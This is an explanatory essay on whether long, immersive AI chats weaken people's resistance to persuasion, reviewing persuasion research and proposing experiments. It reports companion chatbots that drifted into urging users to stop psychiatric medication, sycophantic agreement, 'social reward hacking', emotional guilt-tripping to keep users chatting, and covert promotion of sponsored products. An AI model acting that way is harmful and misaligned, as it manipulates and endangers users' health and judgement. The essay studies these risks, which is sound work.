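# Do long, absorbing conversations with AI weaken resistance to persuasion?

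## What resistance to persuasion is and what could weaken it

Resistance to persuasion is whatever makes a person's view change less in response to a message, such as arguing back, doubting the source or refusing to listen. Social psychologists have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with speeches, essays and advertisements that last a few minutes. People now also talk with chatbots, sometimes for hours at a time, and some return week after week to an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or therapist. Experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's minds, but whether long use makes people less able or less willing to scrutinise what they read is a separate question.

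One tester spent two hours with "Therapist", a character on the companion site Character.AI, posing as an adult with anxiety and depression who took antidepressants and was unhappy with their psychiatrist and medication plan. According to the tester's account in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot's replies increasingly reflected the user's negative feelings about the psychiatrist and the drug. Later replies laid out a personalised plan for tapering off, and eventually urged the user to disregard the psychiatrist and taper under the chatbot's guidance. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes a similar change in two characters that had at first discouraged the test user from stopping medication abruptly.

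The patient was fictional, so nobody stopped taking a medicine. But suppose a real patient, an hour into such a chat, reads that the drug does more harm than good. The chatbot would not have produced that message in the first five minutes. Part of the reason is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy; the Consumer Federation of America (2026) lists regular flattery of the user among its findings. The patient may also have become tired, fond of the character and absorbed in the exchange, and may no longer stop to ask how a chatbot would know. Only this change in the patient is a loss of resistance, and readers of harm reports can seldom separate it from the change in the chatbot. Psychiatric Times (2025) mentions a woman with severe mental illness whose "best friend" ChatGPT persuaded her that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should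 stop taking medication. We cannot tell from a single case whether she would have believed the same claim on the first day.

### Reasons, tricks and pressure

If a patient learns from a chatbot that two of their medicines interact, then checks the leaflet and rings the pharmacist, they have changed their mind for a good reason. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them.

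Deception is only part of what people ordinarily call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups philosophers' accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, as trickery or as pressure. An influence can bypass reasoning if, for instance, the target never notices it, so Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "hidden influence". Trickery leaves the target with a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion or misplaced guilt, as when Iago tricks Othello. Pressure can be open. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is still not convinced that the drug is the best choice but agrees to take it for the sake of their relationship.

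Arguing back would not have helped that patient, who already had doubts and gave in despite them. The same could be true of a user who dreads disappointing an AI companion. A researcher who measured resistance only by counting the objections the user thought of would conclude that it had not weakened, even though the user's behaviour had changed.

### How people resist

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, distinguish two kinds of resistance. Outcome resistance is the absence of change after a persuasive message. Motivated resistance is wanting to keep a view and doing something to keep it. Someone who dozes through a sales pitch may show outcome resistance without any motivated resistance, which is one reason why an experiment that finds no change is hard to interpret.

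People who want to resist persuasion can avoid a message by changing the channel or crossing the street to escape a salesperson. They can process it selectively, like a smoker who reasons that lung cancer does not run in the family. They can think of reasons for their own view, or of friends who share it. Most of the worry about long chats concerns a fourth defence, which is contesting the message.

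Counterarguing means producing objections to a message, silently or aloud, while receiving it. Someone who reads that a mattress cures back pain and thinks "my sister bought one and she still aches" is counterarguing. Fransen and colleagues report Wright's view that doubting the source takes less effort, since a person has to judge only who is speaking. A tired user might therefore lose the energy to argue with a chatbot but keep the habit of distrusting it, unless fondness for the chatbot has ended that habit too.

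People can also contest the tactic. Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them, and how. A shopper who sees "only two left" and recognises a sales trick is using it. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored this knowledge. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as consumers' understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain. Whether using it takes effort matters a good deal for long chats, which may tire people, and the findings are mixed. *Persuasion and attitude change* reports Campbell and Kirmani's 2000 finding that people's mental capacity affects whether they infer a persuasive motive. Fransen and colleagues cite later research in which people used persuasion knowledge automatically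 and without awareness. If automatic use is common, fatigue should weaken persuasion knowledge less.

Cognitive load and absorption could both interfere with these defences. Cognitive load is demand on attention and working memory, which leaves less of both for judging a message and arguing against it. For example, a parent who is cooking and minding a toddler has little attention left for a telephone salesman's small print. Absorption is being so caught up in a story or exchange that attention to everything else drops, as when someone reading a novel misses their train stop. Researchers who study stories call this narrative transportation. A story may also give people less reason to argue, because, as Fransen and colleagues explain, people counterargue less when a narrative's persuasive intent is unclear, and may start again when something in the story reveals that intent.

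Other people can strengthen someone's resistance in advance through forewarning or inoculation. Forewarning means telling people that someone will try to persuade them, or what that person will argue for, before they hear the message. For example, a friend might say "they'll push the extended warranty" outside a car showroom. Warnings work better when some time passes before the message, because people use it to prepare objections. But in two meta-analyses by Wood and Quinn, described by Tormala and Rucker (2025) in *Attitudes*, warnings made people defensive about issues they cared about deeply but more receptive on issues that mattered less to them, perhaps because they wanted to seem agreeable. Inoculation, which William McGuire modelled on vaccination, builds resistance by showing people a weakened attack on a belief together with its refutation. For example, a parent might tell a teenager,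 "your friends will tell you one cigarette can't hurt, and here is why they're wrong".

### Careful and careless routes to a changed mind

Counterarguing is central to this research because, according to the cognitive response approach, a message persuades people through the thoughts they have about it. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, explains that people with beliefs and experience of their own on a subject can use them to form counterarguments, while people without them have less to draw on. If a nurse and a bus driver read the same claim about antidepressants with equal attention, the nurse may be the only one to see what is wrong with it.

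*The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) shows how easily circumstances can redirect those thoughts. Fifty students at Ohio State University said whether they favoured a general or a specialised college education. Greenwald then arbitrarily assigned each of them a side to defend in an essay and asked them to judge ten statements on the issue as valid or invalid. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the statements on their side and rejected the others. Students who expected to argue the opposite view accepted about as many from each side. The students then rated their opinion from 0 to 20, with higher numbers favouring specialised education. Before anyone had started writing, those due to argue for it averaged 12.0 and those due to argue against it 9.4. The study involved no conversation, so applying it to companion chats is conjecture.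 But people do play roles in those chats, and taking on a role was enough in this experiment to reduce the usual bias towards one's own side.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built the cognitive response idea into the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s. Elaboration is the amount of thinking a person does about a message, and it depends on motivation and ability. People who think hard about a message judge its arguments on their merits, while those who think little rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. Most people usually fall somewhere in between.

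Tormala and Rucker illustrate the model with an experiment in which students read a case for a new university policy. The case contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, and the policy would start either the next year or in ten years. Students who expected the policy to affect them responded to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated long before responded to the number and found nine weak arguments more persuasive than three. A chatbot can produce nine arguments in seconds, so a user who has stopped weighing arguments and responds to their number would be easy to persuade. The change might not last, because attitudes that people form with little thought tend to be weaker and easier for later messages to change.

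Replications support the model somewhat less firmly than textbooks suggest. One classic finding was that the quality of arguments matters more to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, tested this with 2,365 people. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, strong arguments beat weak ones, but the gap was not reliably larger among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) reports another attempt, at nine sites with 1,219 people and a revised procedure, which found the effect, though it was much smaller than in the original study. Studies looking for a similar effect of long chats will probably need large samples.

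Reducing scrutiny doesn't always increase persuasion, because it may also reduce how much of the message people take in. McGuire recognized in the 1960s that persuasion depends on both reception (taking the message in) and yielding (accepting it). As Tormala and Rucker recount, he used this distinction to explain why people of middling intelligence changed their attitudes most. More intelligent people understood the message better but were also better at arguing against it.

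The same reasoning applies to tired people. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they take it in multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. With invented numbers, an alert reader might have a 0.9 chance of taking in a message and a 0.2 chance of accepting it, which gives 0.18. A tired reader, who takes in less but argues less, might have chances of 0.6 and 0.5, which gives 0.30. For an exhausted reader, with chances of 0.2 and 0.7, the result falls to 0.14. The quality of the argument also matters, because a distracted person overlooks both the flaws in a bad argument and the strengths of a sound one.

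### What "long and immersive" covers

"Long, immersive conversations" can refer to four things that don't always occur together: session length, exposure, absorption and attachment. Session length is the time or number of turns in one conversation, and exposure is the number of conversations over days or weeks. Absorption can come within minutes, as it might for someone new to an interactive horror story. Attachment is a felt bond with an AI system, which can show as sadness at parting or reliance on its advice. A programmer who spends four hours fixing code with a chatbot has a long session but may have no attachment. Someone who says goodnight to an AI companion every evening for a year has short sessions, high exposure and very likely a bond.

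Each could affect resistance in a different way. A long session may add load by tiring the user. Repeated exposure makes a chatbot familiar, and people tend to like what is familiar. In a 1968 experiment by Robert Zajonc, described by Tormala and Rucker, participants rated nonsense words more favourably the more often they had seen them. Liking a chatbot would make its user slower to doubt it. Doubt can also fade over weeks without further contact. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people a message about atomic submarines and attributed it either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The message was more persuasive at first under Oppenheimer's name, but four weeks later the source made no difference, and people who had read the *Pravda* version had moved towards its claims. Attachment could create the open pressure seen in the doctor example, since disagreement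 puts a relationship at risk. We can therefore learn little about a companion someone has used for months from an experiment that varies only the number of turns in one sitting.

### More persuasion and weaker resistance

A longer chat may be more persuasive just because it contains more arguments. Simon describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political topics with 19 language models. Attitudes moved by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a single static message, and models that gave more facts were more persuasive. So an extra half hour of facts could move a user further even if the user scrutinised them as closely as before.

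Resistance has weakened only if the same message moves people more after a long chat than after a short one. Testing this takes a probe message: one fixed persuasive message that everyone in an experiment receives in the same words and from the same source. It also takes comparison groups who read a neutral text in its place, because the chat itself may already have shifted their views. The quantity of interest is then a difference of differences:

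weakening = (probe after long chat − neutral text after long chat) − (probe after short chat − neutral text after short chat)

Suppose the probe claims that an herbal supplement improves sleep, and researchers randomly assign people to the groups, then measure their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100. The numbers below are invented, and the two long-chat rows show alternative results of the same experiment.

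| Group | Neutral text | Probe message | Shift from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 40 | 46 | 6 pp |
| Long chat, result A | 43 | 53 | 10 pp |
| Long chat, result B | 48 | 54 | 6 pp |

In result A the weakening is 10 − 6 = 4 pp, so the long chat left people easier to persuade. In result B it is 6 − 6 = 0. The long chat raised agreement by 8 pp on its own, perhaps because the supplement came up in it, but the probe then raised agreement by the same amount as it did after a short chat. Comparing only the people who had read the probe would wrongly suggest that resistance weakened more in result B, because the long-chat group ends up 8 pp above the short-chat group there and 7 pp above it in result A.

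A negative value would mean that the long chat made people harder to persuade, possibly because they scrutinized the probe more closely or because they were too tired to take it in. Testing both a strong and a weak version of the probe would help tell these explanations apart. The weak version should lose more of its persuasive effect than the strong one if people were scrutinizing more closely, but not if they were too tired to pay attention.

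## Three answers to the question

Researchers and commentators disagree about what such an experiment would find. Some think long, absorbing use weakens people's resistance to persuasion. Others think it changes little, because people keep judging what they read and a chatbot can't make them care about a topic they didn't choose. A third answer is that length matters mainly because chatbots agree with their users, so long use hardens opinions people already hold. Few of these writers had a probe message in mind, so we have to infer what each answer implies for one.

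### Long use lowers the guard

In 2023 a blogger described falling in love with an AI character after chatting for hours without breaks. The blogger hadn't expected or wanted this, and felt powerless to resist it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses the story to introduce a gap in AI safety research. Work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want, mostly assumes that people's wants are settled before the conversation starts. The system learns those wants, and the person corrects its mistakes. But months of affectionate chat may change both what someone wants and how well they judge the system, which makes their corrections less useful. For example, a user who gives an AI companion's financial advice five stars may partly be rating the companionship. The paper argues for socioaffective alignment, which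 means aligning a system with human goals while allowing for how the system and user influence each other.

The argument starts from how readily people treat machines as company. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. According to Kirk and colleagues, people respond this way when a machine gives social cues, such as jokes and greetings, and seems to produce its own words rather than pass on someone else's. Long use alone is not enough, since people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones without coming to see the phone as a friend.

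Exchanges start to feel like a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is easy to replace, and past conversations shape later ones. In early 2025 most chatbots began each session with no memory of earlier ones, and Kirk and colleagues expected personalisation to strengthen the bond. If a companion chatbot remembers that a user's mother had an operation last month and asks how she is, the user will find it hard to replace.

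Closeness then affects judgement. Kirk and colleagues cite studies of human relationships in which people took advice more readily from those they felt close to. Users may also feel indebted to a companion or want to please it, like the patient who took a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor. These findings may not carry over to software, but it is reasonable to assume they do if people respond to it socially.

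People seldom ask what a trusted friend gets out of the friendship, but an AI companion has an owner. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, identifies the priorities of the corporations that own the platforms as the main problem with today's AI. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI system's use of social cues to shape what a user wants or believes, in ways that bring the system longer chats, more disclosures or better ratings but harm the user's long-term well-being. Even if nobody intends it, a system rewarded in training for long conversations could learn to sound hurt when users leave.

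Users may also trust a chatbot before it has proved reliable. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people trust chatbots faster than they trust industrial machinery, and with less regard for how well the system performs, because conversation itself creates an impression of knowledge and care. Telling people they are talking to a machine may not help much. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that some users of the companion app Replika consider it a friend even though they know it isn't human.

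Finally, influence may come where people don't expect it. In the experiments behind *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted sponsored products to shoppers, partly by giving the alternatives only perfunctory descriptions. Shoppers can't dispute praise that the chatbot left out the way they could dispute a claim that one kettle is the best. When the researchers told the chatbots to hide their intent, shoppers rarely noticed the persuasion, although it also worked less well. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes tactics that companions use to keep users talking after they meant to leave, partly by making them curious and partly by provoking them to react against the manipulation. A user who recognises a guilt trip may therefore still stay longer to object to it.

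If this account is right, the probe message should change people's views more after a long, absorbing chat than after a short one, even on a subject the chat didn't cover. But tiredness and friendship would have different effects. A tired user should be easier for anyone to persuade, especially with poor arguments, and should recover after a night's sleep. A user who has stopped doubting a friend should be easier to persuade only when the probe comes from that friend, and sleep should make no difference.

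A large experiment would cast serious doubt on this account if it confirmed that people were absorbed or attached and still found the same shift from the probe. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) already complicates the account. In that study, an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations. A warm manner alone made it less persuasive, as did framing its messages around the user's interests and background. Combining the two made it more persuasive, but neither had a detectable effect through trust. This result counts against the simple idea that friendliness lowers people's resistance, though a warm manner is different from a bond that has grown over months.

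### People stay vigilant

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue on evolutionary grounds that humans must have mental mechanisms for judging what they hear and who is telling them. They call these mechanisms epistemic vigilance. People depend on what others tell them, but others often gain by misleading them. If listeners believed everything, liars would exploit them until listening was no longer useful, and people would stop listening. Because people still listen, Sperber and colleagues conclude that they must have some way of guarding against being misled.

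They compare it to walking down a crowded street. Walkers trust one another not to collide, but each also watches the others' paths, usually without noticing, and pays closer attention when someone lurches towards them. On this view, a user who seems relaxed three hours into a chat may still be monitoring what the AI says. A suggestion that they stop taking their heart medicine should make them more alert.

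In a well-known experiment, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and after each one signaled whether it was true or false. When something distracted people during the signal, they later tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert took this to mean that people believe whatever they understand and need attention to undo the belief. If so, anything that occupies a user's attention would leave them credulous.

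Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements that would be informative even if false, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. For example, learning that it is false that Patrick is a good father tells people something about him. This is a good answer for a patient deciding about medication, but a weaker one for the many small claims in a long chat that don't seem to matter at the time.

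The theory also allows for lapses. Sperber and colleagues accept that distraction can cut vigilance short, and that working out whom to trust, on what, and when takes effort. People often fall back on a general impression of whether someone is competent and means well. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been kind and accurate. An AI companion that has been kind every evening for a year would make an excellent general impression, so people might accept its claims even if their vigilance is working normally. Vigilance makes people hard to fool on average when they deal with other people, but we can't infer that they are hard to fool when they talk to an AI companion.

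The way AI persuasion seems to work also supports the case for little change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, matched chatbots against champion debaters and professional canvassers. The chatbots won, but coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. The chatbots' advantage lay largely in how much they knew and how fast they could present it. Tom Stafford, a psychologist quoted by Techdirt, calls this good news for human reasonableness. Simon notes that adding facts helped in the AI Security Institute's study, whereas tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics did little. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, thinks that most persuasion outside the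 laboratory works by showing people what is in their own interests. If all this is right, a long chat could change minds without making anyone less critical. The reasons it offers could still be false, and vigilance is of limited use against a false statistic that a user can't check.

#### Receiving and accepting a message

A persuader also has to reach people. The political scientist John Zaller separated receiving a message from accepting it, much as McGuire separated reception from yielding. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to chatbots. They object that experiments on AI persuasion nearly always skip the first step, because researchers pay people to read the messages, while a campaign has to compete for voters' attention. With the cost of reaching people included, Chen and colleagues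 estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning, but ordinary campaigning is much easier to expand.

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes laboratory studies as "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their opinions strongly and trust the AI by default. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand people targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections and did worse than expected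 from the polls. This is weak evidence about conversations with AI, because it concerns advertisements and many other things affect election results.

The argument about attention is strong for a stranger's chatbot but much weaker for a companion, because someone who talks to a companion every night already gives it the attention the campaign couldn't get. The user still chooses the topic, and can ignore a stray remark about immigration while complaining about their boss. But the shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* had chosen to talk about shopping, and the chatbots influenced them within that topic. Chen and colleagues themselves expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

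Failed election campaigns also provide little evidence about relationships. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, shares the doubt that laboratory results carry over to the world, but counts building relationships as part of persuasion. Linch notes that the contests with experts were single sessions of 8 to 15 minutes on a preselected topic, which are too short for almost anyone to form a friendship.

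#### What users do in ordinary chats

Records of real conversations are some evidence that people keep checking what chatbots tell them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of cases, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Others may have looked the claim up elsewhere without mentioning it.

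This questioning varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of answers. Someone who had just questioned an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but most of that gap came from differences between conversations, because it became much smaller when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. Scrutiny therefore seems to depend a good deal on the user and the task. Users questioned answers far more often when they wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. The conversations averaged only about five exchanges, though, so we can't tell from them whether a sceptical user is still sceptical after two hours with an AI companion.

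#### What vigilance implies for the probe

If people stay vigilant, the probe should shift their opinions about as much after a long chat as after a short one. It might shift them less if a long chat gives people time to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

This answer would be weaker if people became more likely to accept poor arguments after a long chat on a subject they cared about. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) offers a useful standard, "calibrated vigilance", which means scrutiny in proportion to how unreliable a claim is likely to be. Because a user could pass a simple test of resistance by doubting everything, researchers would need to show that people were still as vigilant in this sense, and could tell good claims from bad ones as well as before.

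### Chatbots strengthen what users already believe

People are better at finding reasons for their own opinions than reasons against them. In *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, Mercier regards this bias as hazardous when someone reasons alone but as a sensible division of labour when people argue. If two friends are choosing a flat, one can make the case for the big kitchen while the other points out the damp. Neither has to be impartial, because each looks for the flaws in the other's case.

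A chatbot that agrees with everything takes the place of a friend who would have looked for problems. Kirk and colleagues describe sycophancy as a by-product of training systems to win users' approval, and cite research in which flattery and agreement biased people's strategic decisions. Some companies see the lack of criticism as an attraction. Replika's chief executive asked how anyone could not fall in love with something that "never criticises you".

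Length matters here because each round of agreement gives the user something to build on. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are excluding him. He describes a meeting, and the chatbot replies that his feelings make sense and suggests two more signs to look for. By the next evening he has found one. He now has more evidence and more confidence, and nobody has asked whether the colleagues were just busy. The test user's conversation with "Therapist" went a similar way. The worst cases are delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot build a false belief together.

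Vigilance gives little protection against this. Sperber and colleagues argue that people accept what they understand unless vigilance gives them a reason to doubt it, and people find few reasons to doubt a claim that fits everything they already think. The man may be fully alert, and may even resist persuasion better than before when his sister tells him that he has misread the meeting.

The effect of a long chat on people's response to the probe should therefore depend on whether the probe supports or opposes their initial leaning. In the herbal supplement example, suppose a probe in its favour raises everyone's agreement by 6 pp after a short chat. After a long chat about the supplement with an agreeable chatbot, the same probe might raise agreement by 10 pp among people who were initially hopeful and by only 2 pp among those who were doubtful. If the groups are equal in size, the average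 is still 6 pp. A researcher who looked only at the average would report that the long chat had no effect on resistance, even though it had lowered resistance in the hopeful group and raised it in the doubtful group. The measured effect in the hopeful group may also be too small if they already rate the supplement near 100 and have little room to move.

The probe should work as it did before on subjects that never came up in the chat. A general loss of resistance, with people becoming easier to persuade in both directions and on unrelated topics, would count against this account. So would a finding that long chats had the same effect whether the chatbot agreed with its user or challenged them.

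### Where the three answers part

Much depends on whether tired or engrossed people stop arguing back even when a claim matters to them. If they do, the reply to Gilbert fails for long chats, and resistance to persuasion does weaken. If they stop arguing back only against claims they don't care about, long chats are less of a worry. The argument from agreement is unaffected either way, because a user who reads their own opinion has no objections to raise.

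Everyone can accept that an hour of conversation may persuade more than five minutes. They disagree about whether a longer session persuades more even when the chatbot presents the same facts and agrees with the user equally often. If it does, something about the long session itself, such as fatigue or absorption, has probably weakened the user's resistance.

Over weeks of use, a bond with a chatbot may build up in a way that tiredness doesn't. Kirk and colleagues warn that research on single exchanges may underestimate the influence of a sustained relationship. Someone who thinks people stay vigilant could answer that regular users also learn a chatbot's faults and that its novelty wears off. Researchers have since run an eight-week field experiment that bears on this question.

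To find out whether a chatbot's agreement weakens users' resistance to persuasion, researchers would need chatbots that are equally warm and talkative but differ in how often they challenge the user. That is hard to arrange because people may find a chatbot less warm when it disagrees with them. If only the agreeable version changes how people respond to the probe, designers could focus on reducing sycophancy rather than limiting long conversations.

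The answers also differ on whether warnings last. Someone who reads "this chatbot may try to persuade you" may have forgotten it two hours later, or may remember it but think it doesn't apply to a companion they have grown fond of. On Sperber and colleagues' account, a warning gives people a reason to be vigilant, and they should become watchful again when a suspicious claim appears. For the man who thinks his colleagues are excluding him, the warning is about the wrong danger, because he is watching for attempts to change his mind while the chatbot keeps telling him he is right.

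## Whether load and absorption stop people from arguing back

The worry about long chats is that people will also stop objecting to claims about their health, money or politics, where this could do more harm than it does with claims about invented Hopi words. Psychologists have looked for this effect since the 1960s by giving people an argument along with a distraction, an absorbing story or a tiring task. Most of these studies used speeches, films and printed pages, so their results may not apply to someone typing to a chatbot.

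### Distraction

In *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, Stiff and Mongeau (2016) describe how one of them shopped for a waterbed in the 1970s. He listened to a long sales pitch and had doubts about the mattress and the heater. Just as the salesman stopped to ask for questions, a second salesman came over, told a tasteless joke and left. The first salesman then asked the customer if he had any more questions before deciding. Former salespeople later told him that shops planned these interruptions and that they helped sales.

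In 1964 Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby proposed that people who disagree with a speaker argue silently as they listen, and that distraction interferes with this. They had college students listen to a professor's speech against fraternities. Some students watched a film of the professor speaking, while others heard the same speech over *Day of the Painter*, an amusing, unrelated short film. The speech persuaded the distracted students more, especially fraternity members, who had the most to object to.

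But they inferred the silent arguing from the students' opinions, and a funny film could also make people more agreeable by cheering them up. In 1970, Osterhouse and Brock instead used flashing lights, which are less enjoyable than a funny film. Stiff and Mongeau report that the lights reduced the number of counterarguments and increased attitude change.

If distraction interferes with thinking in general, it should also prevent favourable thoughts. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested this in 1976. Students listened to a case for raising tuition fees while recording where an X flashed on a screen. The more often it appeared, the less attention they had left for the speech. Some heard arguments that were easy to refute, and others heard ones that were hard to refute.

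| | Little or no distraction | Heavy distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | More objections, less agreement | Fewer objections, more agreement |
| Strong arguments | More favourable thoughts, more agreement | Fewer favourable thoughts, less agreement |

Distraction therefore made the weak argument more persuasive and the strong one less so. Students have good reason to care about fees, so this is some evidence that distracted people stop arguing back even when a claim matters to them.

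Buller combined 38 distraction studies in a 1986 meta-analysis and found little support for the idea that distraction increases persuasion by preventing counterarguments. Distractions unrelated to the message generally made it less persuasive, though the effect was moderate at best, because people understood less of it. According to Stiff and Mongeau, distraction reduced comprehension more consistently than it reduced counterarguing, and minor distractions probably don't reduce comprehension enough to matter.

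An average like this can hide the pattern in the table. If distraction adds 5 points to agreement with weak arguments and takes 5 points off agreement with strong ones, a meta-analysis that mixes the two will show no effect. Buller also doubted that the studies had measured counterarguments well enough to test the idea fairly. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that distraction doesn't make people agree with just anything, but weak evidence that distracted people argue back as much as everyone else.

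Newer research on people who do two things at once, such as browsing the web while watching television, points the other way. Jeong and Hwang (2016), in *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes*, reviewed 49 studies and found that multitasking made people take in less but also made them easier to persuade. An experiment with 182 people who used two screens at once suggests how both can happen. They recognised less of an advertisement afterwards, which made them like the brand less, but they also argued less with the advertisement, which made them like the brand more. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how much of a message people need to take in before it can persuade them, which is very little for a slogan.

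A speaker's own behaviour can also distract listeners, for example standing too close or using intense language. In Buller's analysis, such behaviour made credible speakers slightly more persuasive (average correlation 0.15) and speakers with little credibility slightly less so (−0.10). It was unrelated to counterarguing. A chatbot's jokes and pet names might work the same way, by drawing attention to the character and away from its claims. This would help a character the user already trusts to persuade them, even if they still raised as many objections.

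### Absorption in stories

In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, using *Murder at the Mall*, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Readers rated how absorbed they had been, then answered questions about related beliefs, such as how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. The more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied. In an experiment with 69 people, the more absorbed readers also found fewer "false notes", or passages that rang untrue. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

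Green and Brock mostly relied on readers' own reports of absorption, so readers' existing beliefs could have affected how absorbed they became. Someone who already fears psychiatric patients may become absorbed more easily in a story about a dangerous one. To address this, Green and Brock gave some of the 258 readers in their last experiment instructions that made them less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs moved less towards the story's. This is better evidence that absorption matters, although the instructions may also have changed how much of the story people took in. A reader can also notice few false notes simply because the story is well written.

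Emily Moyer-Gusé's 2008 model of how entertainment overcomes resistance gives several reasons stories might lower people's defences. When a soap opera character catches an infection from unprotected sex, a viewer following the plot may not notice any advice about condoms. This should reduce reactance, the urge to reassert one's freedom when someone seems to be pushing. Absorption should reduce counterarguing, since the viewer's attention is on what happens next. Feeling friendship with a character should also make the advice less irritating. The Institute for Public Relations gives a similar account, in which absorption and identification with characters hide the intent to persuade and leave fewer mental resources for evaluating the message.

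People may not argue back against a chatbot because its intent to persuade is hidden, or because they are so engrossed that they lack the mental resources to think of objections. Discovering the intent should bring their objections back in the first case, but would help much less in the second.

Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled nine experiments that compared stories with other kinds of message. Stories met with less resistance, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.213). If resistance follows a bell curve, the average person who received a story resisted less than about 58% of those who received something else. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Ratcliff and Sun also combined 25 studies of how engaged people were with a story and found that more engaged people resisted less, but the correlation was only −0.131, so engagement accounts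 for under 2% of the differences in resistance. We can't tell from these correlations whether engagement lowered resistance or people who disliked a story's message failed to engage with it.

The effect of absorption also seems to depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Strategic Storytelling*, Krause and Rucker (2020) ran three experiments that presented facts either alone or inside a story. The story made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less so, much as flashing Xs did for arguments about tuition fees. Someone with strong evidence may therefore be more persuasive without a story. In *The persuasive effects of narratives*, a review of 30 earlier reviews, Ma and Nan (2025) found that stories are more persuasive than most alternatives, but the results were mixed for comparisons with statistics.

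This suggests that an absorbing role-play with a chatbot adds most to a character's persuasiveness when its arguments are weak, as with the AI companion that urges someone to stop taking their medicine. But the average effects are small, and unlike a chatbot user, a reader of *Murder at the Mall* can't stop the story to ask a character for evidence.

### Mental fatigue

Tiredness seems the most obvious way for a long chat to weaken resistance, but it has the least reliable laboratory evidence. Much of that evidence comes from research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. On this view, someone who has spent the evening holding back remarks has less self-control left to refuse a second dessert, and perhaps to dispute a bad argument.

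Christian Wheeler, Pablo Briñol and Anthony Hermann tested the second possibility in 2007. Students crossed out letters in a text, and some had to follow a complicated rule that made them override a habit they had just learned. All of the students then read an argument for compulsory exams, a policy students tend to dislike. Those who had done the harder task were more receptive to weak arguments than those who had done the easy one, as we would expect if the hard task had left them less able to argue back.

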